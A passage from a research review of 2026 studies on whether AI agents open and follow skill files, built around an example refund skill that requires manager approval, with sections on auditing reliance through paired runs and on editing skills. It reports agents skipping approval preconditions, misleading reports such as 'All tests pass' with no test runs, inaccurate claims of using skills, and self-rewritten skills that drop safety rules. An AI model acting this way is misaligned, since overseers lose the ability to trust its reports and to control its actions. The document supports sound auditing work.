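Mistakes about files are also easier to correct. Wu and colleagues' system gives the file and line for each capability it finds in code. If it warns the manager that the refund script transmits a credential, someone who can read code can open the script, see that the credential goes to the payment company, and dismiss the warning within minutes. After a worrying result from a test of the model, the manager has no comparable place to look.

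The advantage is smaller for prose than for scripts, because an agent may ignore even a sound instruction. Inspecting a skill also shows only what the skill adds, so a manager who reads the refund skill doesn't learn what else the model can do with a payment key.

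## Do agents do what their skills tell them?

Suppose the manager has read the whole refund skill and checked that the script matches the text. A customer then asks for $500 back, and the agent sends the money without writing to anyone. It may never have opened the skill file, or it may have opened it and skipped step 5. Either way, premise 4 fails, because the agent's behaviour didn't depend on the file. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents make these mistakes.

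### Opening a skill and following it

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, break skill use into three parts. *Trigger* is 1 if the agent retrieves the skill file during a run and 0 if it doesn't. *Compliance* is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carries out, and *boundary* is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respects. The combined score for a run is

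SU = trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary).

For the $500 request, suppose the skill has four equally weighted steps and one prohibition, against issuing anything before a manager approves. An agent that opens the file, completes three steps and waits for the manager scores 1 × (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.825. An agent that never opens the file scores 0, even if it handles the refund correctly. One that completes all four steps, including writing to the manager, but sends the money without waiting for an answer scores 0.7. The shop would mind that last run most, but the score measures how much of the skill an agent followed, not how much harm its lapses could do.

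Han and colleagues narrowed 105,586 public skills to 79 that contain rules a strong model is unlikely to follow without reading them. They built 177 tasks around these skills, with real files in isolated containers, and worded the requests to avoid revealing the procedure. Eight models attempted the tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The researchers graded the attempts with fixed checks on the logs and output files where possible, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the rest.

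The best average score was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. Three of the models show the main patterns:

| Model | Harness | Runs in which it opened the skill | Compliance once opened | Average SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 97% | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 97% | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 94% | 0.638 | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 88% | 0.626 | 0.559 |
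| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 32% | 0.638 | 0.267 |
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 71% | 0.599 | 0.421 |

In Claude Code, the eight models opened the skill in anywhere from 32% to 97% of runs, but once they had opened it, their average compliance ranged only from 0.58 to 0.64. In Codex, the models that had rarely opened skills in Claude Code opened many more. GPT-5.5 followed them less closely than it had in Claude Code and lost first place to Claude Opus 4.8. A shop that moves its agent to another harness can't assume that the agent will follow the refund skill as well as before.

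Agents generally respected prohibitions more often than they completed steps, perhaps partly because an agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing. The exception was skills for security and compliance, where agents completed a reasonable share of the steps but scored lowest on respecting prohibitions. This is worrying because a broken prohibition is likely to matter most in such work.

The test behind all these figures is deliberately hard, because Han and colleagues removed any requirement that a strong model would meet anyway. In the refund skill, that would probably mean dropping the check on who placed the order and keeping the internal address. But even when the rules are easier, agents often break at least one if there are many of them. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 842 tasks and scored how the agents worked separately from what they produced.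 Claude Opus 4.8 kept 87.9% of the process rules on an average task but kept all of them on only 27.7% of tasks. The best model kept every rule on 28.7% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 2.4%. Small lapses add up quickly, so an agent with an 88% chance of keeping each of eight independent rules has only a 36% chance of keeping all eight.

### Rules that govern other rules

Unlike most of the other steps, step 5 of the refund skill controls when the agent may carry out step 6. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests rules of this kind. It distinguishes eight relations between instructions. One is a precondition, such as the manager's approval, which must hold before an action is valid. Another is an override, a stronger rule that takes precedence when two rules apply. The 86 test cases come from public skills. Each combines a plausible request, sometimes with mild pressure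 such as "unblock this", with a folder of files in which a violation would leave traces.

Agents broke the skill's rule in 35% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and harness. They failed on preconditions in 38% to 86% of cases. Overrides failed 25% to 100% of the time, though only a handful of cases tested them. In one case, a skill for clinical notes required the agent to delete the notes after processing them, but the agent finished the visible task and left them on the disk.

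These rates describe hard cases, not everyday use. Chen and colleagues chose rules with serious consequences, and their grader counted a run as a violation if it found any sign of one, even alongside signs of compliance. On a subset of 16 runs, giving priority to the signs of compliance would have lowered the violation rate from 37.5% to 18.8%. The highest and lowest rates are also consistent with 57 cases rather than 86. The other four models' rates range from 40% to 57%.

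### Why agents depart from their skills

The simplest reason an agent doesn't follow a skill is that it never reads the instructions. In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) installed popular skills where agents could find them and asked for presentations, posters, websites, charts and reports. In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, agents opened the relevant skill file about 48% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only about 20% of the time. When the request told agents to use the skill, the average rose to 94%, but agents still skipped some steps and acted against others.

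Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have chosen which skills to open. Even with an explicit instruction, it opened fewer than half of the skills for charts and reports but more than 95% of those for presentations. Ying and colleagues suggest that it consults a skill only when it expects the skill to help. This is sensible for charts, which a strong model can draw unaided, but dangerous for refunds, because the $200 limit appears only in the skill file.

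Other text in the context also competes with a skill. When Han and colleagues increased the number of installed skills from one to ten, agents missed the right one more often, usually because they opened no skill at all. Going from ten to thirty made little further difference. Han and colleagues also put the full skill into the agent's initial instructions, which helped models that seldom opened skills but barely changed how well a model followed a skill it would have opened anyway.

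An agent may find text while working that contradicts its skill. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a skill and a retrieved passage, such as a skill with rules for vegan cooking and a passage with a classic tiramisu recipe. Their benchmark, SourceClash, has 1,271 tasks, each with several versions of the passage. The models' answers satisfied the skill's rules 25.7% of the time when the passage partly conflicted with them, and 78.2% when the passage repeated them.

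With the skill and no passage, the rate was only 32.7%, so most of the difference between supportive and conflicting passages comes from the supportive ones helping, and less from the conflicting ones doing harm. The test used single prompts instead of working agents, and mostly older or smaller models. It shows that a stray web page about refunds could mislead an agent, but not how often this happens to current agents.

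Unclear writing partly explains why agents don't follow their skills. Chen and colleagues asked three people to read the skills behind 12 violations, and the readers could work out the safe action in every case. But when the researchers rewrote the skills to make conditions and priorities more prominent, without changing the policy, violations fell from 11 of the 12 cases to 5.

An agent is sometimes right to depart from its skills. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same skills in nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of 87 tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. One scheduling task came with skills that favoured integer programming, a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved it in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one run with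 the same skills, GPT-5.5's solver stopped, so the model switched to a rougher method that the task allowed, and succeeded. A low compliance score can therefore reflect good judgement, though this is very unlikely if the agent skipped a manager's approval.

### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models in these studies are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models seem to follow skills better. Among the eight models that Li and colleagues tested, the average share of process rules followed rose by about 2.2 percentage points for each month later that a model was released. Missed triggers may also be getting rarer. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that agents using Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read a skill in 93% to 100% of runs.

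Reading a skill doesn't guarantee success. On one set of business tasks in *Learning by Doing*, skills turned failure into success on 73 to 94 tasks, depending on the model and its settings, and success into failure on 14 to 32. In 3 to 9 of the tasks that went from success to failure, the agent had read the skill made for that task. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), an audit of 29,820 runs, likewise found that most failures came after the agent had read the relevant skill. Neither result separates agents that ignored a skill from agents that followed it and failed, so both are weaker evidence about compliance than the SKILL-USE scores.

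### Moving the procedure into the harness

A simple remedy is to have the agent list the skill's conditions before it starts and check its work against the list before it finishes. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 on 11 cases it had failed, and violations fell to 4. The method still depends on the model following its own checklist.

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written skill into a program, so that the program rather than the model sets the order of the steps. A language model first lists the skill's requirements and links each one to its source passage. It then arranges them in a graph of operations, with the conditions under which each may run. After checks and repairs, fixed rules translate the graph into the program that controls the agent.

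If the shop compiled its refund skill into a program, the program would find the order, have the model judge whether the customer's reason fits the policy, and work out the amount. For refunds above $200, it would write to the internal address and run the payment script only after an approval came back. The model would still decide whether a scratched blender counts as damaged, but it couldn't skip the manager's approval from inside the program.

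Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 skills for work such as privacy compliance, audits and clinical reports, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. Agents working from the plain skill file met an average of 26% to 54% of the applicable requirements, depending on the model. One of the four models was Claude Opus 5, so the low scores weren't confined to old or small models. All four models, including the small Llama-3.1-8B, scored 100% with programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled. An automatic method that rewrote the skills to raise this same score helped much less, taking GPT-4o from 32.6% to 37.2%.

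Despite the perfect score, the program didn't enforce every requirement. On average, 83.7% of a skill's requirements became part of the program's structure, and the rest remained instructions that the model could ignore. GPT-5 drafted the requirements, experts corrected them, and GPT-5 then judged whether agents had met them. The program can force the model to make a judgement but can't ensure that the judgement is right. For example, one skill forbids sending patient data to a vendor without a signed agreement. If the model wrongly decides that a message contains no patient data, the program may let it through.

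The compiler can also lose requirements, and it dropped 2.5% of them when GPT-5.6 Sol was the compiling model. Compilation also makes a bad procedure harder to escape, so an agent might not be able to abandon it as GPT-5.5 abandoned its solver. Like Skillware's contracts, the compiled program controls only what passes through it, so the shop would still need to enforce permissions separately.

### What an auditor needs from the logs

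An auditor can read in a skill file which rules an agent is supposed to follow, but only a record of the run can show whether the agent followed them. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service in regulated industries, describes an insurance case in which GPT-5.4 mini broke rules about the steps leading up to a review it submitted. All the required fields in the review were correct, so an auditor who saw only the review would have passed it.

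The agent's own account of what it did isn't reliable enough either. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log contained no test runs.

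The shop therefore needs the harness to log each action in order. For a $500 refund, the log should show a message to the approvals address, then a manager's reply, then the payment. Even that sequence wouldn't prove that the skill caused the agent to wait, since the agent might have waited without the skill.

The auditor should also check each rule separately. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 changes that coding agents had made to real software projects with 621 versions of the instruction files that such agents load at the start of every session. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. If the refund skill follows the same pattern, an agent could have a high overall compliance rate and still never wait for a manager.

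## Can an observer tell whether a skill shaped a decision?

Even a perfect log for a $500 refund doesn't show that the refund skill made the agent wait for a manager. Many companies require approval for large payments, and a model that learned this in training might wait without any instruction. If the agent writes to the approvals address, that is better evidence that the skill influenced it, because the address appears only in the skill.

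A skill can also influence an agent without leaving an obvious mark in the log. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They ran seven combinations of model and harness on 40 audits, with and without the skills installed. The agents' reasoning and mix of actions differed significantly between the two sets of runs in six of the seven combinations. In two of those six, one of them Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the agent never opened a skill file, so an auditor searching the logs for opened skills would have found nothing. The agent had seen only the skills' names and descriptions, which may have been enough to change how it worked, though something else that differed between the two batches of runs could also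 explain the result.

### Measuring reliance by intervention

To find out whether a skill mattered, someone has to run the same case without it. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance by comparing the agent's decisions with and without the skill, holding the model, task and settings fixed. Reliance is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, if the agent pays the $500 at once without the refund skill but waits for a manager when it has the skill, its decision relied on the skill.

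Hu and colleagues then compare reliance with what the agent claims, which gives four cases:

| | The agent claims it used the skill | The agent doesn't claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the skill changes the decision | Faithful use | Silent uptake |
| Removing the skill changes nothing | Performative use | Correct rejection |

Their fidelity score summarizes how well the claims match reliance over many cases:

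fidelity = 2*n*₁₁ / (2*n*₁₁ + *n*₁₀ + *n*₀₁).

Here *n*₁₁ counts faithful uses, *n*₁₀ silent uptakes and *n*₀₁ performative uses. This is again the F1 score, with the agent's claims that it used a skill as the positive predictions and its reliance on the skill as the condition to detect.

In a hypothetical set of 100 refund requests, removing the skill changes 30 of the decisions, and the agent claims to have used the skill in 95. If 28 of those claims are about decisions that changed, there are 28 faithful uses, 2 silent uptakes, 67 performative uses and 3 correct rejections. Fidelity is 56 / (56 + 2 + 67), or about 0.45. An agent that claimed to use the skill every time would score slightly higher, 0.46, so a middling score doesn't mean the claims carry any information.

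### The BACKTRACE experiments

Hu and colleagues call their method BACKTRACE and their collection of tests BackroomBench. They tested twelve small or mid-sized models: Qwen2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in three sizes each, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. They ran all twelve on 300 logic problems and six of the twelve on 283 competition mathematics problems as well.

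The logic problems use invented words. A model reads many rules, for example that every numpus is a lorpusoid, and must decide whether a statement about Alex is true or false. A proof takes two to ten steps, and false trails lead to the opposite answer. The main skill, Forward Chaining, tells the model to apply each rule only in its stated direction. Like all the skills in the study, it is a short text with no scripts.

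Each model answered every problem under seven conditions, one of which supplied no skill. After giving its final answer, the model was asked in a separate request whether it had used the supplied skill, which was listed by name. GPT-5.4 mini shows the pattern most clearly. Without a skill, it got only 29% of the logic problems right, which is worse than guessing, probably because of the false trails.

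| What GPT-5.4 mini received | Change in accuracy | Answers that changed | Runs in which it claimed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct skill | +52 points | 56% | 100% |
| A paraphrase of it | +56 | 58% | 100% |
| A misleading version that also allows rules to run backwards | +50 | 54% | 100% |
| The correct procedure under another skill's name | +50 | 53% | 100% |
| Another skill's procedure under the correct name | −1 | 14% | 100% |
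| An irrelevant skill | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The improvement came from the skill's procedure and hardly at all from its name. The same was true of GPT-5.4 nano and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The other nine models gained at most a few points from the correct skill, so their results provide little evidence either way. Most models did about as well with the misleading version as with the correct one, but GPT-5 mini, which had solved nearly every problem unaided, fell to 81% with the misleading version.

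The models' claims about using a skill barely tracked whether their answers depended on it. With the correct skill, every model claimed to have used it in at least 97% of logic runs, while the share of answers that depended on it ranged from 1% to 56%. Fidelity ranged from 0.01 to 0.72. In mathematics, the models claimed use in at least 87% of runs, but removing the correct skill changed only 7% to 20% of answers. No model's fidelity exceeded 0.43 in any mathematics condition. In a check on the logic problems, asking for the answer and the claim together barely changed the claims.

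Models varied more in whether they reported using irrelevant skills. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 never reported using one in the logic test, though 31% of its answers changed. In one of those cases, the rules implied that Alex was loud. The model answered "False" without a skill and "True" with an irrelevant skill called Problem Formalization, which it then listed as unused.

### Can someone else tell from the trace?

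An outside reader might do better than the agent's own account. Hu and colleagues tried four ways of predicting reliance from a single run, using 3,600 logic runs in which 34% of the decisions relied on the skill:

| Signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims it used the skill | 32% | 90% |
| The reasoning mentions forward chaining | 37% | 8% |
| The reasoning resembles the skill's text | 31% | 45% |
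| A language model judges that the skill affected the answer | 31% | 69% |

None of the four signals is much better than picking runs at random, which would be right 34% of the time. Flagging every run would give an F1 of 51%, higher than the best signal's 47%. Reliance is a difference between two runs, so the trace of a single run doesn't contain the information needed to detect it.

Teams of agents make the source of a decision harder to trace. Hu and colleagues gave a skill to one specialist in a team, then asked the team which skill had mattered and who had supplied it. For four of the twelve models, the team never correctly named both the skill and the specialist when removing the skill changed the team's answer. When nobody had a skill, teams still named a skill or a source in 59% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. That range probably overstates how much they made up. One team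 that did have a skill credited "logical reasoning" and "derivation", and the scoring would count a similar reply from a team without a skill as a false report.

### Using a skill without needing it

An agent may be telling the truth when it says it used a skill, even if that use is classed as "performative". It may have followed the procedure step by step and reached an answer that it would have reached anyway. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can't rule this out, since the model may have learned an equivalent procedure in training. In a further test on 200 easy logic problems, eight models got everything right with and without the skill and still claimed to have used it, which could be true even though they didn't need it.

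The experiments show that an agent's claim about its skills is nearly useless for predicting what would happen without the file, which the shop needs to know before it edits or deletes anything. They don't show that agents lie about their skills.

"Silent uptake" has a similar problem, because almost any extra text can change an answer the model is unsure of. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 48% of the true-or-false problems right unaided. An irrelevant skill changed 44% of its answers, compared with 29% for the correct skill. The model was close to guessing, and new text in the prompt effectively made it guess again, so the higher figure is not good evidence that it relied more on the irrelevant skill.

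Answers can change even when the prompt doesn't. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding model attempted 980 tasks twice under the same settings, and 11.5% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), researchers removed a component from a system that identifies rare diseases. The component runs after the diagnosis and can't affect it, but the rerun still changed whether the right disease ranked first for 57 of 624 patients. Hu and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't measure this kind of noise. Noise could account for some of their smaller reliance figures, especially among the weaker models, but not for a gain of 50 points that vanishes when the procedure changes.

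### When the wording of a lesson hardly matters

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, applied the same idea to agents that learn from their own past attempts. These agents save their experience as text and leave the weights unchanged. Some of the text is raw step-by-step records of earlier successes. The rest is condensed lessons, such as advice to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict. These lessons resemble written skills more closely than the raw records do.

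The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers four such systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, including household chores, websites and factual questions. Zhao and colleagues emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied or corrupted the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant ones or filled the space with strings of symbols. Then they measured how often the agents succeeded.

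Damaging the raw records usually lowered the agents' success rate, but damaging the lessons usually didn't. On household chores, a team of agents using Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with everything intact, 47.8% with irrelevant records, and 77.6% with symbols in place of the lessons. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in one set of records, while some changes to its lessons slightly improved its results. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single-agent system followed the same broad pattern.

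Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents had ignored the lessons only because they could read the raw records instead. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash carry out tasks on websites using a system that stores lessons but no raw records. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless ones made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro was similarly insensitive to the lessons' content.

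Zhao and colleagues give three explanations:

- **The lessons are often vague or don't fit the case.** One lesson told a shopping agent not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. A customer wanted to know the refund on a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent cited the lesson, skipped the details and failed, whereas without the lessons it opened them and succeeded.
- **The model gives more weight to other text.** The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen3 models. The lessons contributed little, and the record of the current attempt dominated in the later layers.
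- **The model may already know enough.** On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its experience intact and 63% to 65% after each of the changes to its records or lessons.

The corruption test is weaker than it sounds. In the published example, error codes replace a few words and the advice remains easy to understand, so a model that carried on as before may still have been using the advice. The irrelevant lessons and the symbols are better tests.

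Success rates can also hide changes that cancel out. When Hu and colleagues put the wrong procedure under the correct name, the smallest Qwen2.5 model got 42 more logic problems right and 46 others wrong, so its accuracy moved by about one point. Something similar may have happened with the lessons, since the shopping agent clearly acted on one. The results support the claim that the content of lessons often made little difference to average success, but not the stronger claim that agents ignored it.

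The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Forward Chaining gave a specific procedure to models that were failing without it, while many of the lessons gave general advice to models that could manage without it. If this explains the difference, the refund agent should rely heavily on the $200 limit and the approvals address, which it can't get anywhere else, and very little on the instruction to find the order first.

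### Stronger models and longer tasks

The BACKTRACE experiments used short text skills, single questions and no frontier models. Evidence suggests that stronger models can also depend on written notes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with a folder for notes and no assigned goal. Deleting the notes on one technique afterwards made agents worse at the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief from the notes made them better.

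Reliance can be harmful as well. In *REM* (2026), a document drawn from earlier coding work lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 47.5% to 39.4%, though the test was run only once. Training can also lead an agent to use its files more often. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for completing long tasks that required them to save their own working notes. Between the first and last quarters of training, the share of attempts in which a model saved something, read it back and used it rose from 8.0% to 20.9%, excluding notes the system required. The study counted how often this happened but did not test whether the models relied on the notes. The files in all three studies were memories and notes, not skills written by someone else, so they are only indirect evidence about a refund skill.

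Comparing only final answers misses a skill's influence on how the agent works. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on 49 programming tasks with and without a skill. The average share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points with the skill, and it didn't change on 45 of the tasks. But the paired logs differed in 696 places, for example in which files the agent edited. On one task, the skill's last instruction was to save and document the work. The agent stopped there and skipped the checks it ran without the skill, and its score dropped from 100% to 80%.

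Not all 696 differences come from the skills, since two runs without any skill would also have differed in places. Each condition was run only once, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues call their comparison descriptive, not causal. Still, the shop should care about more than the final amount. Two $150 refunds look identical in the accounts even if the agent checked for earlier refunds in only one case.

### What an audit needs

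An auditor who wants to know whether the refund skill makes the agent wait for a manager needs paired runs, one with the skill and one without it. Both should start from the same state, in a copy of the shop's systems where no real money moves. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) uses paired runs to revise skills. It compares the tool calls, decisions and files from the two runs and doesn't need a score for either, which is useful when nobody has defined the right outcome.

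One pair of runs isn't enough, because results are noisy. Both *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) report that results vary from run to run even with the model's temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness from its choice of words. The auditor therefore also has to rerun the case with the skill in place to see how often the decision changes by itself. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) calls this baseline a replica floor and recommends always reporting it, since it takes only one extra batch of runs.

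*Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026), which is about AI systems that answer questions about videos, subtracts such a baseline. Adapted to skills, the calculation is

net reliance = (share of runs that change without the skill) − (share that change with the skill still there).

Suppose the agent originally waited for a manager before paying the $500. The auditor reruns the case twenty times with the skill and twenty times without it. The agent pays without waiting in one of the runs with the skill and in thirteen of the runs without it. Net reliance is 65% − 5%, or 60 points, so the skill accounts for most of the waiting. If the agent had paid without waiting in only two of the runs without the skill, the difference would be 5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with twenty runs of each kind.

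Deleting the skill tests whether its presence matters. To test whether the agent depends on the content of step 5, the auditor should also run the case with that step replaced by unrelated text of the same length. This second test is needed because Zhao and colleagues' web agents did about as well with meaningless lessons as with real ones. The result is a rate for cases like this one. It can't show why the agent waited on a particular occasion, because even an exact rerun might have gone differently.

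## What happens when a skill is edited?

Paired runs can test an edit as well as a deletion. If the manager lowers the limit in the refund skill from $200 to $100, an auditor can give the agent the same $150 request with each version of the file. The agent should pay at once under the old version and wait for a manager under the new one. Even this small change is easy to get wrong, because the limit appears in both step 4 and step 5. If the manager changes only step 4, the file no longer has an instruction for a $150 refund.

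### When a person changes a rule

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, measured how real edits to skills change models' answers. For each rule they took from those that maintainers had added to public skills, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. For example, a note-organizing skill had gained an instruction to read a particular index file. With the old version, none of 80 answers from 16 models named that file, and with the new version 43 did.

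Across those 16 models, adding a rule raised the share of compliant answers by an average of 41 percentage points. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or file path missing from the old version. So edits push behaviour in the intended direction, but these models were fairly small and had the whole skill in their prompt. When four agents had to decide whether to open the skill, they kept only about half of the improvement in their actions on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it.

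Lowering a limit replaces a rule instead of adding one. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) covers this case by comparing coding agents that had an outdated instruction with agents that had the corrected one. Both models tested, a Claude Haiku and a Claude Sonnet, used the outdated method more often when the file still described it. But the correction mattered only if the task led the agent to what the line described. When the outdated line gave the wrong location for some code, no agent went there, because the bug report or the tests led it to the right file within two steps. Agents also rarely revealed where an outdated method came from, citing the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of the 133 runs that used one.

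### Why the old behaviour can persist

The simplest reason is that the agent read the file before the edit. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent working on a shop's software read in a file that orders of at least 100 qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold in the file to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answered that it didn't qualify, because the old number was still in its conversation. Similarly, a refund agent that opened its skill this morning could keep using the $200 limit all day.

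Starting a new session clears the conversation but not the agent's stored summaries, which may also contain the old limit. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends version numbers and staleness checks so that the harness can detect when to refresh or retire a stored entry. The old limit may also remain in other files, such as the refund policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that commits (saved sets of changes) that revised a skill were more likely than other commits of similar size to change harness configuration files, so maintainers often seem to need to update both.

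The model's own habits are harder to clear. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, identified the parts of expert-written skills that a model wouldn't have written itself. They tagged those parts and asked agents to carry them into their plans as written. All six models then completed more tasks, by 4.8 percentage points on average, although the tags added no new know-how. This suggests that agents had been neglecting the places where a skill departs from the usual way of working. (The gains ranged from 1.1 to 12.6 points, and the smallest amounts to one task out of 87.)

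A check after the edit should therefore start in a new session, with stored summaries cleared or updated, and let the harness load the skill as it normally would. The manager should also search the folder and the agent's memory for the old limit. The test requests should include refunds between $100 and $200, because an $80 or $300 refund should get the same result under either version. As with deletion, each request should be run more than once.

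### When software curates the library

Some systems adjust a skill library automatically, using evidence about which skills help. TrackRL scores each skill by its average effect. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average can hide effects that cancel out across tasks, so its system, ASSAY, estimates each skill's effect on each task separately.

Like TrackRL, ASSAY randomly selects which skills the agent sees and compares success rates with and without each one. It runs each of 15 development tasks 12 times, for a total of 180 runs per model, and each skill has a 40% chance of being included in a run.

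For GPT-5.1 and a library of 103 skills, the estimated effects of over 90% of the skills varied by more than 0.40 between tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. One skill is a rule to check that names in notes match the agent's contacts before requesting money. Its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where names can be ambiguous, and −0.67 on tasks within a single app, where the check was a distraction. Its average effect was −0.03, so a curator looking only at averages would have missed both the benefit and the harm.

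The 90% figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. Each estimate compares about five runs with about seven, and the researchers calculate that a skill with no effect on any task would also pass the 0.40 threshold nearly every time. Testing the estimates on new tasks gives better evidence. For each new task, ASSAY finds the eight most similar development tasks and hides the skills that seem to hurt performance on them. This raised GPT-5.1's completion rate on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 77.4%. When the researchers hid the best-scoring skills instead, performance fell by 4.7 points. The estimates therefore help identify which skills suit which tasks, but they can't establish how many of the 103 skills help on some tasks and hurt on others.

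Editing a skill can make an agent better at some requests and worse at others. Suppose a shop adds a step to its refund skill that tells the agent to read a customer's full order history. The agent may then catch people who claim the same refund twice, but lose track of a simple request about a broken blender. The shop should compare results for each kind of request before and after the edit, because the overall success rate might not change.

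ASSAY sometimes splits a skill that helps on some tasks but hurts on others. For example, one rule was to go through every page of a list of results, which helps when comparing products but wastes steps when buying a known item. ASSAY replaced it with two rules, each with a condition for when it applies. It keeps a split only if agents do at least as well on the development tasks as before.

An edit's effect also depends on how often the model uses the library. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly improve machine-learning programs while storing lessons from earlier attempts. On average, gpt-oss-120b selected more than six stored lessons per attempt, while GPT-6 Sol selected about one every two attempts. The paper also tested three ways of curating the lessons. Deleting those that had gone unselected for five rounds worked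 best, with an average gain of 4.1% over no curation, compared with 3.0% for turning successful lessons into permanent rules and 2.2% for merging similar ones. The differences are small, and a rule for rare emergencies could easily go five rounds without use and be deleted.

### When the agent rewrites its own skills

Agents already do much of the editing. In the public skills that Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied, more than a third of the commits that revised a skill carried the signature of an AI agent or bot. Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a model keeps rewriting a skill without learning whether its changes help. They gave expert-written skills to six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and told them to identify problems and improve the text. Each model did this for thirty rounds, with each new version replacing the last, and then worked as an agent using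 the rewritten skills.

Rewriting made the skills worse. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 points after thirty. All six models finished with lower pass rates than they started with, even though each was using skills it had rewritten itself.

To see what the text was drifting towards, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. These approximate the model's prior, or what it would write about the topic by itself. Over the first few rounds, the rewritten skills became more like the model's own, and then the overall similarity levelled off. They also split each expert skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and code blocks. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared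 in none. A language model judged which items survived, and a second judge found a similar gap on a sample.

An edit to the refund skill would probably keep the instruction to find the order, but it could lose the $200 limit and the approvals address. Items outside the model's prior were often dropped, though some were only weakened. For example, the rule to wait for a manager might become advice to consider seeking approval for large refunds, which a busy reader could mistake for a harmless rewording.

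Guo and colleagues then restored lost items to the thirtieth version to see which ones mattered. They also ran the experiment on written policies for airline and retail customer service, which are closer to the refund skill. The pass rates were:

| Test | Original text | After 30 rewrites | Lost items outside the prior restored | Other lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, average of six models | 40.2% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% |
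| Service policies, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0% | 25.6% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Service policies, GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.6% | 18.9% | 37.8% | 19.5% |

In a deletion test, the researchers removed about a quarter of the text from each original SkillsBench skill, taking either items outside the prior or the same number of words from other items. Removing items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while removing other items raised it by 0.6 points.

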